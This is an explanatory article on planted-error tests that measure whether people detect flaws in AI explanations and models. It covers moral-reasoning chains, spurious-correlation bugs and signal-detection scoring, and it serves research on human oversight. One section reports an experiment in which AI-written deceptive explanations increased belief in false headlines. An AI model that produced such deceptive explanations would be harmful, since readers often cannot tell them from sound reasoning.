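# Detecting planted errors and model bugs as a test of whether people understand AI explanations

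## What is a planted-error test, and where does the method come from?

A planted-error test checks whether a person has understood an explanation. An experimenter deliberately puts a flaw into the material, shows it to the person and records whether the person finds it. Researchers use these tests on explanations from artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI systems now give reasons along with their answers, and a person deciding whether to rely on an answer may have little else to judge it by. Asking people whether they followed the reasons is easier than finding out whether they did.

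In this field, an explanation is any account a person gets of why a system produced a given output. A language model (a program that generates text) can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Other explanations, called post hoc, come from applying a separate method to a model after training. One such method is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output and often shows the scores as a heat map over a picture.

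The flaw can be in the explanation itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, took 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and used a model that accepts images to write step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. In an invented example, the picture shows a car in a parking bay, and the reasoning notes a disabled-parking sign and the car's lack of a permit, then concludes that the driver did wrong. The researchers had a second model pick out the sentences on which the verdict depended, and then altered one of them. In the parking example, they might delete the step about the permit, rewrite it to contradict an earlier step, or add an ambulance that the picture does not show. Each of 800 participants then read one scenario with one chain of reasoning and answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or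 logical error?"

The flaw can also be in the model that the explanation describes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to judge bone age from X-rays of the hand. For some classifiers, they first added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The tag has no medical connection with age, but it predicts the label (a spurious correlation), so the classifier learns to rely on it. The test is whether a person who doesn't know about the tag can tell from explanations of the classifier's outputs that something is wrong with the classifier.

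The parking case tests whether people can spot a flaw in the explanation, while the X-ray case tests whether they can use an explanation that is supposed to be accurate to spot a flaw in the model. If people miss the hospital tag in the X-ray case, the experimenter has to work out whether they overlooked it or the explanation method never revealed it. Researchers usually call a flaw that the experimenter puts into an explanation or an answer a planted error, and a defect that the experimenter builds into a model, typically by altering its training data, a planted bug.

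### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most such tests also include clean items, which are explanations or models with no planted flaw, so there are four possible outcomes. The percentages in the table come from the participants whom Park and colleagues showed either a planted contradiction or a clean chain.

| | Person flags a flaw | Person accepts the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item with a planted flaw | Hit (69.0%) | Miss (31.0%) |
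| Clean item | False alarm (15.5%) | Correct rejection (84.5%) |

The bottom row is needed because a hit rate alone doesn't show whether someone can tell flawed explanations from clean ones. Someone who complains about every explanation will score 100% hits without reading any of them. Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells flawed items from clean ones, from criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the person requires before complaining.

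Each participant saw only one item, so these percentages describe the group and don't show how reliably any individual detects errors. The question also allowed only yes or no, so a participant who answered yes because of a harmless phrase, without noticing the contradiction, still counted as a hit.

The same four terms apply to models. Flagging the classifier that relies on the hospital tag is a hit, and flagging a sound classifier is a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary classifiers that ignored the tag.

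### Why plant a flaw when real ones exist?

Experimenters who plant an error know in advance what the right answer is. If they instead collected the mistakes that AI systems make on their own, somebody would have to decide which explanations were really flawed. That decision is open to dispute for moral verdicts, and it can be close to impossible for models, whose worst defects do not show up in accuracy figures. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes these defects as cases where the model is right for the wrong reasons, meaning that it gets the answers its developers want on the data they have, but by a rule that will fail elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable list of such defects in existing models.

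Planting also lets the experimenter vary only the flaw. A collected bad explanation may be vague, long-winded and wrong, and a reader's complaint could be about any of these. If the experimenter edits one sentence of a sound explanation, people's responses to the two versions can be compared, and any difference must come from the edit. Park and colleagues did not use this advantage fully, because they assigned each scenario to only one condition. Their clean and contradictory chains therefore concern different scenarios, and the comparison relies on the differences between scenarios averaging out.

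The experimenter has to check that the intended error is present. When two annotators checked a sample of 120 of the altered chains, they confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended second error in 3.3%. The check matters more with a model, because the model may not learn a planted pattern if the data offer an easier rule. Idahl and colleagues also criticize many evaluations for showing people only inputs affected by the bug. This skips much of the developer's job, since a real bug of this sort may affect a small minority of inputs and the developer has to find one of them first.

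### Readers, programmers and journal reviewers

The method is older than AI explanations. In the 1970s, psychologists of reading began to study comprehension monitoring, meaning how readers keep track of whether they understand a text, by putting faults into passages. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave elementary-school children short essays that contradicted themselves. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than ones they had to infer, and even twelve-year-olds judged many of the inconsistent essays comprehensible.

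Markman's account of why children miss inconsistencies still usefully describes what an error-detection test demands. A child has to take in and store the information, draw the inferences that show the two claims conflict, hold both claims in mind, and compare them. In further studies she had children repeat the sentences, so that both claims were in mind, and warned children that there was a problem to find. She concluded that third to sixth graders can carry out these steps but do not do so spontaneously. *What causes children's failures to detect inconsistencies in text* later found that most failures came at the start of this sequence, with children more often failing to retain the information than to compare it. On this evidence, a miss can come from a failure at any step, and the score alone does not show which.

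Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, ran a small version of the test and came to doubt the method. They wrote four ten-sentence stories and planted one out-of-place sentence in each. A story about a day at the circus, for instance, had "My mother's best dish fell off the dinner table and broke" in the middle. Twenty sixth graders read the stories as "consultants" judging whether other sixth graders had written something that made sense. After each story, an experimenter asked up to ten questions, beginning with "Any comments?" and working up to "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" Only five of the nine good readers (56%) and two of the eleven poor readers (18%) mentioned all four planted sentences.

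One of the four planted errors did not work as intended. Some children assumed that the teacher in a story about a church was at Sunday school, which made the odd sentence fit. Without that story the shares rise to 88% and 45%, so a good part of the apparent failure was due to the experimenters' choice of error.

Winograd and Johnston were more bothered that they could not tell whether the children had failed to notice the errors or had only failed to mention them. A child may be shy of criticising an adult's materials, trust that the writer means something sensible, or expect the next sentence to clear things up. Some adults in an earlier experiment by Baker passed over planted errors because they were reading for the main ideas and felt they had grasped those. Winograd and Johnston also worried about the kind and placement of errors, questions that coach readers along the way, and reliance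 on people's reports of their own thinking.

Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, presented stories to third and sixth graders one sentence at a time and measured their reading times. Both groups slowed down at the inconsistent sentences, but the sixth graders were more likely to look back at the inconsistency and to report it afterwards. The younger children evidently reacted to the inconsistency as they read, even when they reported nothing. A test that counts only reports would score those children as having missed it.

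Programmers arrived at planting errors separately, through fault seeding, which dates to the 1970s. One engineer adds known faults to a program, and others test it without knowing where the faults are. Suppose the engineer seeds 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 native faults, meaning ones nobody planted. The testers caught 75% of the seeded faults. If they catch native faults at the same rate, the program started with about 30 / 0.75 = 40 native faults, and about 10 remain unfound. In general, if testers find *s* of *S* seeded faults and *n* native ones, the estimated total of native faults is *nS/s*.

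Engineers seed faults in software to judge the testing and the program, not to measure whether a tester understands the code. But the method shares an assumption with every planted-error test, that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the natural ones. If the seeded faults are crude, the testers look better than they are and the estimate of remaining faults comes out too low. Idahl and colleagues similarly say that a bug planted in a text classifier should use a pattern that could occur in ordinary data, partly because people will otherwise spot it in the raw examples without needing an explanation.

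The version of the test that uses experts came from medical journals. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, enlisted 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and sent them three test papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for the lowest average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article about the failings of peer review. The same article reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

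The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers may reject a paper because they found the error, or they may look harder for errors in a paper that already seems weak.

Schroter and colleagues also randomised the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and the training made little difference. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has since gathered ten studies of reviewer training and concludes that it may slightly improve the detection of errors. The low scores in Schroter's study are hard to attribute to inexperience, as one might with schoolchildren, because a leading journal relied on these reviewers to find such faults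 in the same sort of document.

### What a detection adds to a rating

Planted-error tests are needed because adults are bad at judging whether they have understood something. Baker (1989), a review of research on adult readers, describes them as "remarkably unsuccessful" at assessing how well they have understood a text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) called the mistaken belief that one has understood the "illusion of knowing".

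A rating of "I understood this" measures a feeling of understanding, which people can have without understanding. In the study by Park and colleagues, people who missed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, and people who read a clean chain gave it 3.23. Apparently, a flawed chain feels much like a sound one to readers who miss the flaw. To detect the flaw, a reader has to take in a claim, see what it implies, and notice that it conflicts with another claim or with the picture. An experimenter can check that against a known answer. Readers can also get hits through luck or general suspicion, so the test includes clean items to account for this. Misses are harder to interpret, because a reader who says nothing may have noticed the flaw and forgiven it.

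## How often do readers notice an error planted in an AI explanation?

In Park and colleagues' test with 400 moral scenarios, about two in three readers noticed when a short chain of AI reasoning contradicted itself or described something that wasn't there, and about two in five noticed when a step was missing. About one in six also reported an error in a chain that had none. The reliability of these rates depends on how the researchers made the chains and whether readers liked the final verdict.

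### Making the chains

Park and colleagues took their scenarios from MORALISE, a collection of pictures with short texts that annotators have labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. They used 200 of each and prepared two answers per scenario, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with a verdict that contradicted it. This made 800 items for 800 participants.

GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the clean chains. The researchers instructed it to describe only what the picture and text contained, to skip no critical step and to finish with a verdict. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, screened the results. The researchers then read all 800 chains and regenerated any that failed. Before discussion, the checkers agreed on 96.6% of chains, and most of their disagreements were about whether a step was missing.

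The researchers kept each edit as small as they could. To create a contradiction, they negated the main claim of one sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. Here is the invented parking example in full, following that rule.

| Clean chain | The same chain with a planted contradiction |
|---|---|
| 1. The picture shows an empty car in a parking bay. | 1. The picture shows an empty car in a parking bay. |
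| 2. A sign reserves the bay for drivers with a disabled-parking permit. | 2. A sign reserves the bay for drivers with a disabled-parking permit. |
| 3. The car displays no permit. | 3. The car displays no permit. |
| 4. Only permit holders may park here, so this driver is keeping the bay from someone who needs it. | 4. Anyone may park here, so this driver is keeping the bay from someone who needs it. |
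| 5. What the driver did is morally unacceptable. | 5. What the driver did is morally unacceptable. |

The altered fourth sentence has the same structure as the original and leads to the same verdict, so someone skimming could easily miss it. Deleting the third sentence instead would plant an omission, and adding an ambulance to the first would plant a hallucination, a detail with no basis in the picture or the text.

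Each item also got one of three tones at random. The hedged version used words like "may" and "seems", the neutral one "likely" or "suggests", and the confident one "clearly" or "without doubt". The three versions differed in length by only about a word and a half on average, so length is unlikely to explain a difference in responses.

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After answering the question about errors, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The median participant took 6.8 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under one minute, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation for the missed errors.

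### What the readers reported

| Chain | Said there was an error | When the verdict matched the label | When the verdict went against it | Mean agreement (1–7) | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

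Each row covers roughly 200 people, so each overall rate is uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way. The difference between contradictions and hallucinations could therefore be chance, but the gap between those two and omissions is far too large for that.

According to Park and colleagues, the gap exists because readers can see a contradiction or an invented ambulance on the page, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what the argument needs and see that the chain doesn't supply it. This fits with Markman's finding that children caught explicit contradictions more often than ones they had to infer. Six AI models that judged the same chains also had the most trouble with omissions.

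It's less clear that every missed omission is a failure, because people often leave obvious premises out of arguments and listeners fill them in. If the chain about the parking bay never mentions the permit, but the picture plainly shows a bare windscreen, a reader may supply the step without noticing it was missing. That reader has arguably understood the argument. Another reader may have accepted the verdict without asking whether the driver had a permit. Both answer "no error" and count as misses. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future work should separate missing inferences from omissions of things too obvious to say. Until then, the 60% miss rate for omissions is best read as an upper limit on how often readers were fooled.

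A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. The share who did so was 50.4% for hedged chains, 47.0% for neutral ones and 40.5% for confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues say this tone suppresses scrutiny, and they found the largest effect on omissions. But these averages must include the clean chains, because the three flawed kinds alone average 58%. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, with people becoming less willing to report errors rather than reading less well.

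### Does agreeing with the verdict hide the flaw?

Participants who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), as were those who trusted the system more (−0.45). These correlations don't establish that people stop checking once they like the answer, because everyone answered the question about errors first. Someone who has just said that the reasoning is faulty will probably give the verdict a lower mark. Park and colleagues also say that their findings do not show that agreement reduces attention.

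The comparison between verdicts that matched the label and verdicts that went against it is better evidence, since the researchers controlled which verdict each person saw. When the verdict matched the label, 55% of readers caught a contradiction, compared with 82% when it went against the label. Reports of an error in clean chains also rose, from 4% to 27%, and this 23-point increase is close to the 27-point increase for contradictory chains. Disliking a verdict evidently makes readers more likely to report an error, whether or not there is one. Testing whether it also makes them better at spotting errors requires a measure that separates sensitivity (how well they tell flawed chains from clean ones) from criterion (how readily they report an error).

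The 27% is also hard to interpret because a reader could reasonably say that a "clean" chain with the wrong verdict must contain an error somewhere. Such a chain passes every check for missing steps, contradictions and inventions, but reaches a conclusion that most annotators reject. Its reasoning may rest on the wrong consideration or treat a small harm as a large one, and the three error types don't cover this. The label is also only the annotators' consensus on a moral question, and a reader may have good grounds to reject it.

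The results with matching verdicts, where the AI's answer looks right, avoid most of this trouble. They are also more worrying for anyone who hopes that people will check an AI's reasoning. Readers almost never raised a false alarm in these cases, but 45% missed a contradiction, 49% missed a hallucination and 69% missed an omission.

Readers who reported a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, against 3.12 from those who missed one. Park and colleagues also counted how many people missed the flaw and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. The main text reports 27.5% for omissions, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. The appendix reports 42% and 35% for omissions under the two kinds of verdict, which cannot average to 27.5%. The exact rate for omissions is therefore uncertain, but it is well above the other two in both sets of figures.

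### How common are omissions in real AI output?

Park and colleagues collected unedited chains from six models on 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2 look for errors in them. They report that omissions, which readers catch least often, were the most common error for every model, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains examined. They call this a prevalence–detectability gap.

The ranking is more credible than the percentages. In a rerun on 50 scenarios with the original prompt, only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains contained any error, so the larger figures may be shares of the errors rather than of the chains. The judging prompt also falsely flagged errors in 20% of the chains that the researchers had already certified as clean, which is not far below 23%. Human annotators agreed with 92% of the judge's labels in a sample, which is some reassurance, but the judge had to distinguish omissions from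 sensible abbreviations, and the researchers had trouble doing that in their own clean chains.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found a similar pattern in feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. Any student would spot some of the errors, such as the mention of birds and fishes in a question about owners of dogs and cats. Others were fluent but wrong explanations of a concept, including eight that treated an ordinal variable (one whose values have an order, like exam grades) as if its values were only names. Many of the fluent ones left out something that the question or the learning goal required, rather than saying something plainly false. The researchers did not test whether students noticed the errors, so the division into easy and hard ones is their judgement.

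### What happens to people's own answers

Asking people whether they see an error measures only what they say about the explanation, not how a wrong explanation affects them if they accept it. To study those effects, researchers have given people wrong explanations and then looked at their decisions and beliefs.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Most people know little about these styles, and the researchers chose them because they are easy to confuse. After a short pretest, one group of 40 worked alone, one got an AI's answer, one got the answer with a correct explanation, and one got the answer with an incorrect explanation. The AI's answer was always right, but an incorrect explanation might justify calling a building Art Nouveau by citing features of another style.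 The researchers made sure that people could not spot the mistake just by looking at the photograph, though participants could open a description of the three styles to check the explanation.

| Support during the task | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
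| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People with incorrect explanations did worse during the task than people with correct ones. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than one photograph in twelve. People with incorrect explanations did about as well as people who got no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their claim that incorrect explanations cause a "misinformation effect", damaging people's ability to do the task by themselves later. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) repeats the claim in its review of earlier work. The gap in later unaided accuracy, 63.3% against 72.5%, was not statistically significant (p = .085), and the researchers report no support for their hypothesis on this point. People who had read incorrect explanations still improved on their pretest scores by 11.2 points, against 13.7 for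 those who had read correct ones. A written test in which participants described each style in their own words gives somewhat better evidence. Those with incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who saw only the AI's answers. But they did not score significantly below those with correct explanations, which is the most relevant comparison.

The study also doesn't show whether anyone noticed the planted error. A participant who opened the descriptions, saw that the justification fitted a different style, and concluded that the AI was unreliable would have caught the error, but might then override a correct answer and lose a point. Another participant who ignored the explanations and copied every answer would get full marks. Accuracy in this design can fall because the explanations misled people or because people noticed the error, and researchers could distinguish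 the two only by asking participants about the explanation itself.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also paired correct AI advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles. They called the resulting influence on participants the "XAI halo effect" (XAI means explainable AI). *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* summarises an earlier experiment on identifying birds, in which incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

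In these experiments the advice could be right while the reasons were wrong. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied cases where both were wrong. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each statement true or false, with or without giving a reason, and participants could revise their rating. About half of this feedback was deceptive, which participants learned only at the end.

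With news headlines, a false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation written by GPT-3 raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, a bit under half the label's effect in each case. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

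Danry and colleagues also looked at whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the explanation, if true, would guarantee that the label was true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI called it true because the organisation was launching a bus tour to publicise a campaign, which doesn't establish that there was an event of that name. Participants believed false headlines less when the explanations were invalid, and the researchers take this as a sign that people can resist bad arguments. That is possible, but people who were rejecting bad arguments should also have believed true headlines more when the AI gave invalid explanations for calling them false. If anything, they believed them less, though this result was not significant.

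The paper's illustration lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and marks as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, although flight recorders are bright orange. The results above concern headlines, not trivia, but this error is a reason for some caution about the study's materials.

Danry and colleagues add to the flagging rates a measure of the harm when no one has raised the possibility of an error. They asked participants only what they believed, and many accepted what the explanation suggested. Park and colleagues, by contrast, asked participants to consider whether the reasoning was faulty.

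### Beyond moral questions

Neither 69% nor 39% can be taken as the rate at which people in general catch errors in AI explanations. Park and colleagues recruited paid online workers, did not measure what they knew about AI or the subject, and had each of them read only one item. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day reads hundreds of answers, most of them fine, and may stop checking or may learn where the system tends to go wrong. A one-item study can't show either effect. Expertise might also help, although the *BMJ* reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study were experts and found only about a third of the major errors planted in a paper.

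The disputed answers are probably the most serious limit. Mathematics avoids this problem, because a calculation with correct premises and valid steps must have the right answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers plant a single error in chains of reasoning about grade-school maths, general reasoning problems and questions that draw on several documents. Participants have to locate the error and then choose its type from a list, which is a stricter test than answering yes or no. The planted errors are wrong calculations and wrong premises. "Missing reasoning step" is on the list, but the researchers never plant one, so the experiment can't show whether omissions are as hard to see in maths as in moral reasoning.

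*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten explanations each of grade-school maths problems, some with planted errors, mainly to compare ways of displaying the reasoning. The problems may have been too easy to test whether students understood the explanations. All of the students had taken a mathematics course beyond high school, and a student who can solve a problem can catch a wrong answer without following the explanation. The moral scenarios have a different weakness, because their right answers are open to argument.

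The people who most need explanations are usually those who can't work out the answer themselves. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) make this point about language-learning software in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*. The learners who receive faulty feedback are the least equipped to recognise it. The researchers argue that teachers often miss the faults too, but give no detection rates. Patients and legal clients are in much the same position as the learners. Spitzer and colleagues cite two studies of wrong explanations in those fields, one in healthcare and one on law and criminal justice. These dealt with how useful people found the explanations and how far they trusted the AI. Neither field appears to have a published experiment that plants omissions, contradictions and hallucinations in a model's reasoning and counts how many readers notice.

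## How can a score separate skill at finding errors from plain suspicion?

A reader who flags every explanation catches every planted error, so a hit rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. Park and colleagues' readers caught more contradictions when they saw an unwelcome verdict, but they also raised more false alarms, so the two rates alone don't show whether they were better at spotting errors or only quicker to complain. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't settle this, because the difference still depends on how readily people complain (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides separate measures of skill and suspicion.

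### Two curves and a cut-off

Suppose that each explanation gives a reader an impression somewhere on a single line from "seems fine" to "seems badly wrong". Clean explanations vary, since some are clumsy and seem a little off while others read smoothly, and the theory assumes that their positions form a bell curve. Flawed explanations form a second bell curve closer to the "badly wrong" end, since a contradiction usually makes an explanation seem worse. The curves overlap because a well-hidden contradiction can seem fine and a clumsy but sound explanation can seem suspicious.

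The reader doesn't know which curve an explanation came from, so they can only pick a cut-off and flag whatever seems worse. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of the flawed curve beyond the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of the clean curve beyond it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. *H* can rise without *F* rising only if the curves move apart or get narrower, which means the reader has got better at telling the two kinds of explanation apart.

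The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"). Readers with the same *d′* are equally skilled, but their hit rates can differ widely depending on where they set the cut-off for flagging an explanation. Suppose three readers all have a *d′* of 1.5. One flags anything that seems worse than the average clean explanation, and catches 93% of the flawed ones but wrongly flags 50% of the clean ones. Another puts the cut-off halfway between the peaks, catching 77% and wrongly flagging 23%. The third, more cautious, puts it at the peak of the flawed curve, catching 50% and wrongly flagging 7%.

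To work backwards from the rates to the curves, the theory uses the function *z*, which turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Half of a bell curve lies below its mean, so *z*(0.5) = 0, and about 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so *z*(0.84) is about 1. The formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The cut-off lies −*z*(*F*) above the mean of the clean curve and −*z*(*H*) above the mean of the flawed curve. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the gap between the means. The criterion, *c*, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the means. It is positive when the reader is reluctant to flag and negative when the reader flags readily.

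Both formulas assume that the two curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. On the same assumption, *d′* converts into a number that is easier to picture:

area under the ROC curve = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Φ reverses *z*, turning a position back into a proportion. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots *H* against *F* for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the proportion of times a reader would pick the flawed explanation when shown a flawed and a clean one side by side. The area is 0.5 for someone who can't tell them apart and 1 for someone who always can.

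### What the readers of moral reasoning scored

Readers in Park and colleagues' study flagged 15.5% of the clean chains. Since *z*(0.155) is −1.02, their cut-off was about 1.02 standard deviations above the mean for clean chains.

| Planted flaw | *H* | *z*(*H*) | *d′* | *c* | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | −0.27 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
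| Hallucination | 66.3% | 0.42 | 1.44 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

All three rows share one cut-off because there was only one set of clean chains, and readers couldn't know before reading which kind of flaw to expect. The *c* value is higher for omissions because their flawed curve sits closer to the clean curve, which lowers the halfway point and leaves the same cut-off further above it. This doesn't mean that people were more cautious about omissions.

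With about 200 people per row, each *d′* is uncertain by roughly ±0.3, so the ranking from the raw hit rates holds.

Disliking a verdict made people readier to report flaws, but there's no sign that it made them better at finding them. When the verdict went against the label, *d′* fell from 1.88 to 1.53 for contradictions, from 1.26 to 0.56 for omissions, and from 1.78 to 1.39 for hallucinations. The cut-off for reporting a flaw also fell, from 1.75 standard deviations above the clean mean to 0.61.

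These results don't show that dislike made them worse. A 4% false-alarm rate among about 100 people is about four people, and one or two more would change *d′* noticeably. Some of the objections counted as false alarms about wrong verdicts may also have been justified. The formula assumes that the curves are equally wide, and they may not be. If flawed chains vary more than clean ones in how wrong they seem, which is plausible, the formula makes cautious readers look more skilled than they are and suspicious readers look less skilled. That alone could produce a gap in this direction.

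### Why pooled scores tend to come out low

The *d′* for all contradictions together, 1.51, is lower than the *d′* for either kind of verdict alone, because readers who saw a welcome verdict had very different cut-offs from readers who saw an unwelcome one. Averaging the two groups' hit rates and false-alarm rates before applying the formula makes the differences in cut-off look like extra noise, so the curves seem to overlap more than they do for either group.

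The same thing presumably happens within each group, as some people are more suspicious than others. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people whose skill and bias are comparable. Morey et al. (2008) show that averaging over people or items distorts the estimates in memory experiments, and that collecting more data does not remove the distortion. They recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's skill and cut-off together with those of the group.

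Park and colleagues can't use that remedy because each participant saw only one chain, which is too little to calculate an individual *d′*. Showing only one chain did keep participants from learning what kind of flaw to look for. The values in the table probably understate how well a typical reader tells flawed chains from clean ones.

### How many explanations should each person read?

Estimating *d′* reliably takes more judgments than most studies collect. Suppose a reader judges ten flawed and ten clean explanations, catches seven flaws and raises no false alarms. The false-alarm rate *F* is then 0, so *z*(*F*) is minus infinity and *d′* is infinite. That estimate is wrong, because with more clean items the reader would eventually have raised a false alarm.

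A widely used fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of flawed items and to the number of clean items. Here *H* becomes 7.5/11 and *F* becomes 0.5/11, which gives a *d′* of 2.16. If the same reader had raised one false alarm, *d′* would have been 1.57, more than half a standard deviation lower.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this log-linear correction with an alternative that changes only the rates of 0 and 1. He simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of skill, cut-off and number of trials, which ranged from 20 to 400. The log-linear estimates were less biased and always erred on the low side, whereas the alternative sometimes overestimated observers' skill. For an unbiased observer, the log-linear estimates were close to the truth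 above about 50 trials. They were less accurate for observers with extreme cut-offs, and the alternative was worse still. With 100 trials, the alternative gave an average *d′* of 0.56 for a simulated observer who flagged 95% of the clean items and had a true *d′* of 1. A short test therefore measures a very suspicious reader's skill badly.

The score also has random error. For a reader with the hit and false-alarm rates that Park and colleagues found for contradictions, the standard approximation gives a margin of about 1.2 either way with ten items of each kind, 0.8 with 25 and 0.4 with 100. An experimenter who only wants to compare groups can average out this error by recruiting more people. That doesn't remove the bias from the correction, so each person still needs to see a couple of dozen clean and flawed items. Certifying that a particular person is good at catching errors would take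 about a hundred of each, and by then the person will have learned a lot about the errors the experimenter plants.

Confidence ratings give more information per item than yes-or-no answers. The reader rates each explanation from 1 (surely fine) to 4 (surely flawed), and the experimenter can then work out what the reader would have answered at three different cut-offs. Here are invented results for a reader who rated 100 clean and 100 flawed explanations.

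| Ratings that count as a flag | *F* | *H* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 10% | 40% | 1.03 |
| 3 or 4 | 25% | 65% | 1.06 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 50% | 85% | 1.04 |

The theory predicts this near-constant *d′* if the two curves are equally wide. If *d′* climbed steadily as the cut-off got stricter, the flawed curve would be wider than the clean one, and the experimenter should report the area under the ROC curve instead. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a yes-or-no test can't check whether the curves are equally wide. Hautus also recommends ratings because they reduce the need for corrections.

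### Asking where the flaw is

None of these measures separates complaints about a planted contradiction from complaints about a harmless phrase. A stricter test counts a hit only when the person also names or locates the actual flaw.

About 15.5% of readers complained about a clean chain. Suppose the same share would have complained about a flawed chain whether or not they noticed its flaw, and everyone else complained only if they noticed it. The share who noticed is then (*H* − *F*)/(1 − *F*), which is 63% for contradictions, 60% for hallucinations and 28% for omissions. These are rough estimates, because the formula comes from a different theory, in which a reader either notices a flaw or doesn't and there are no degrees of seeming wrong. Still, more than a quarter of the apparent hits on omissions may have been complaints about something else.

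Asking for the location also makes lucky guesses rarer. A reader who knows that one of five steps is wrong and picks at random will be right 20% of the time. If every chain contains exactly one error and the reader must choose a step, the score doesn't depend on how sure readers must be before they report an error, and the share of correct choices measures skill directly. But this only works if the reader knows there is an error, which someone using an AI system doesn't. When some chains are clean, the experimenter has to decide how to score a reader who flags a flawed chain but points to the wrong step. Counting this as a hit rewards luck. It is more sensible to count it as a miss and report how often it happens, because a reader who does it often is suspicious but not good at finding errors.

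Asking for a reason is even stricter, but someone must then judge whether the reason is good enough. This is easy when the error is a wrong sum, but two graders could reasonably disagree when it is a missing moral premise.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In Park and colleagues' study, about three-quarters of the chains had a planted flaw. Real explanations may have serious flaws much less often, in which case a flag from the same reader would be less likely to be correct.

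If readers with the same rates as in the study checked 1,000 explanations, 20 of which contained a contradiction, they would catch 69% of the 20, or about 14. They would also flag 15.5% of the 980 clean ones, or about 152. About 8% of their 166 flags would be right. If half of the explanations contained a contradiction, about 82% of the flags would be right, although the readers' skill would be the same.

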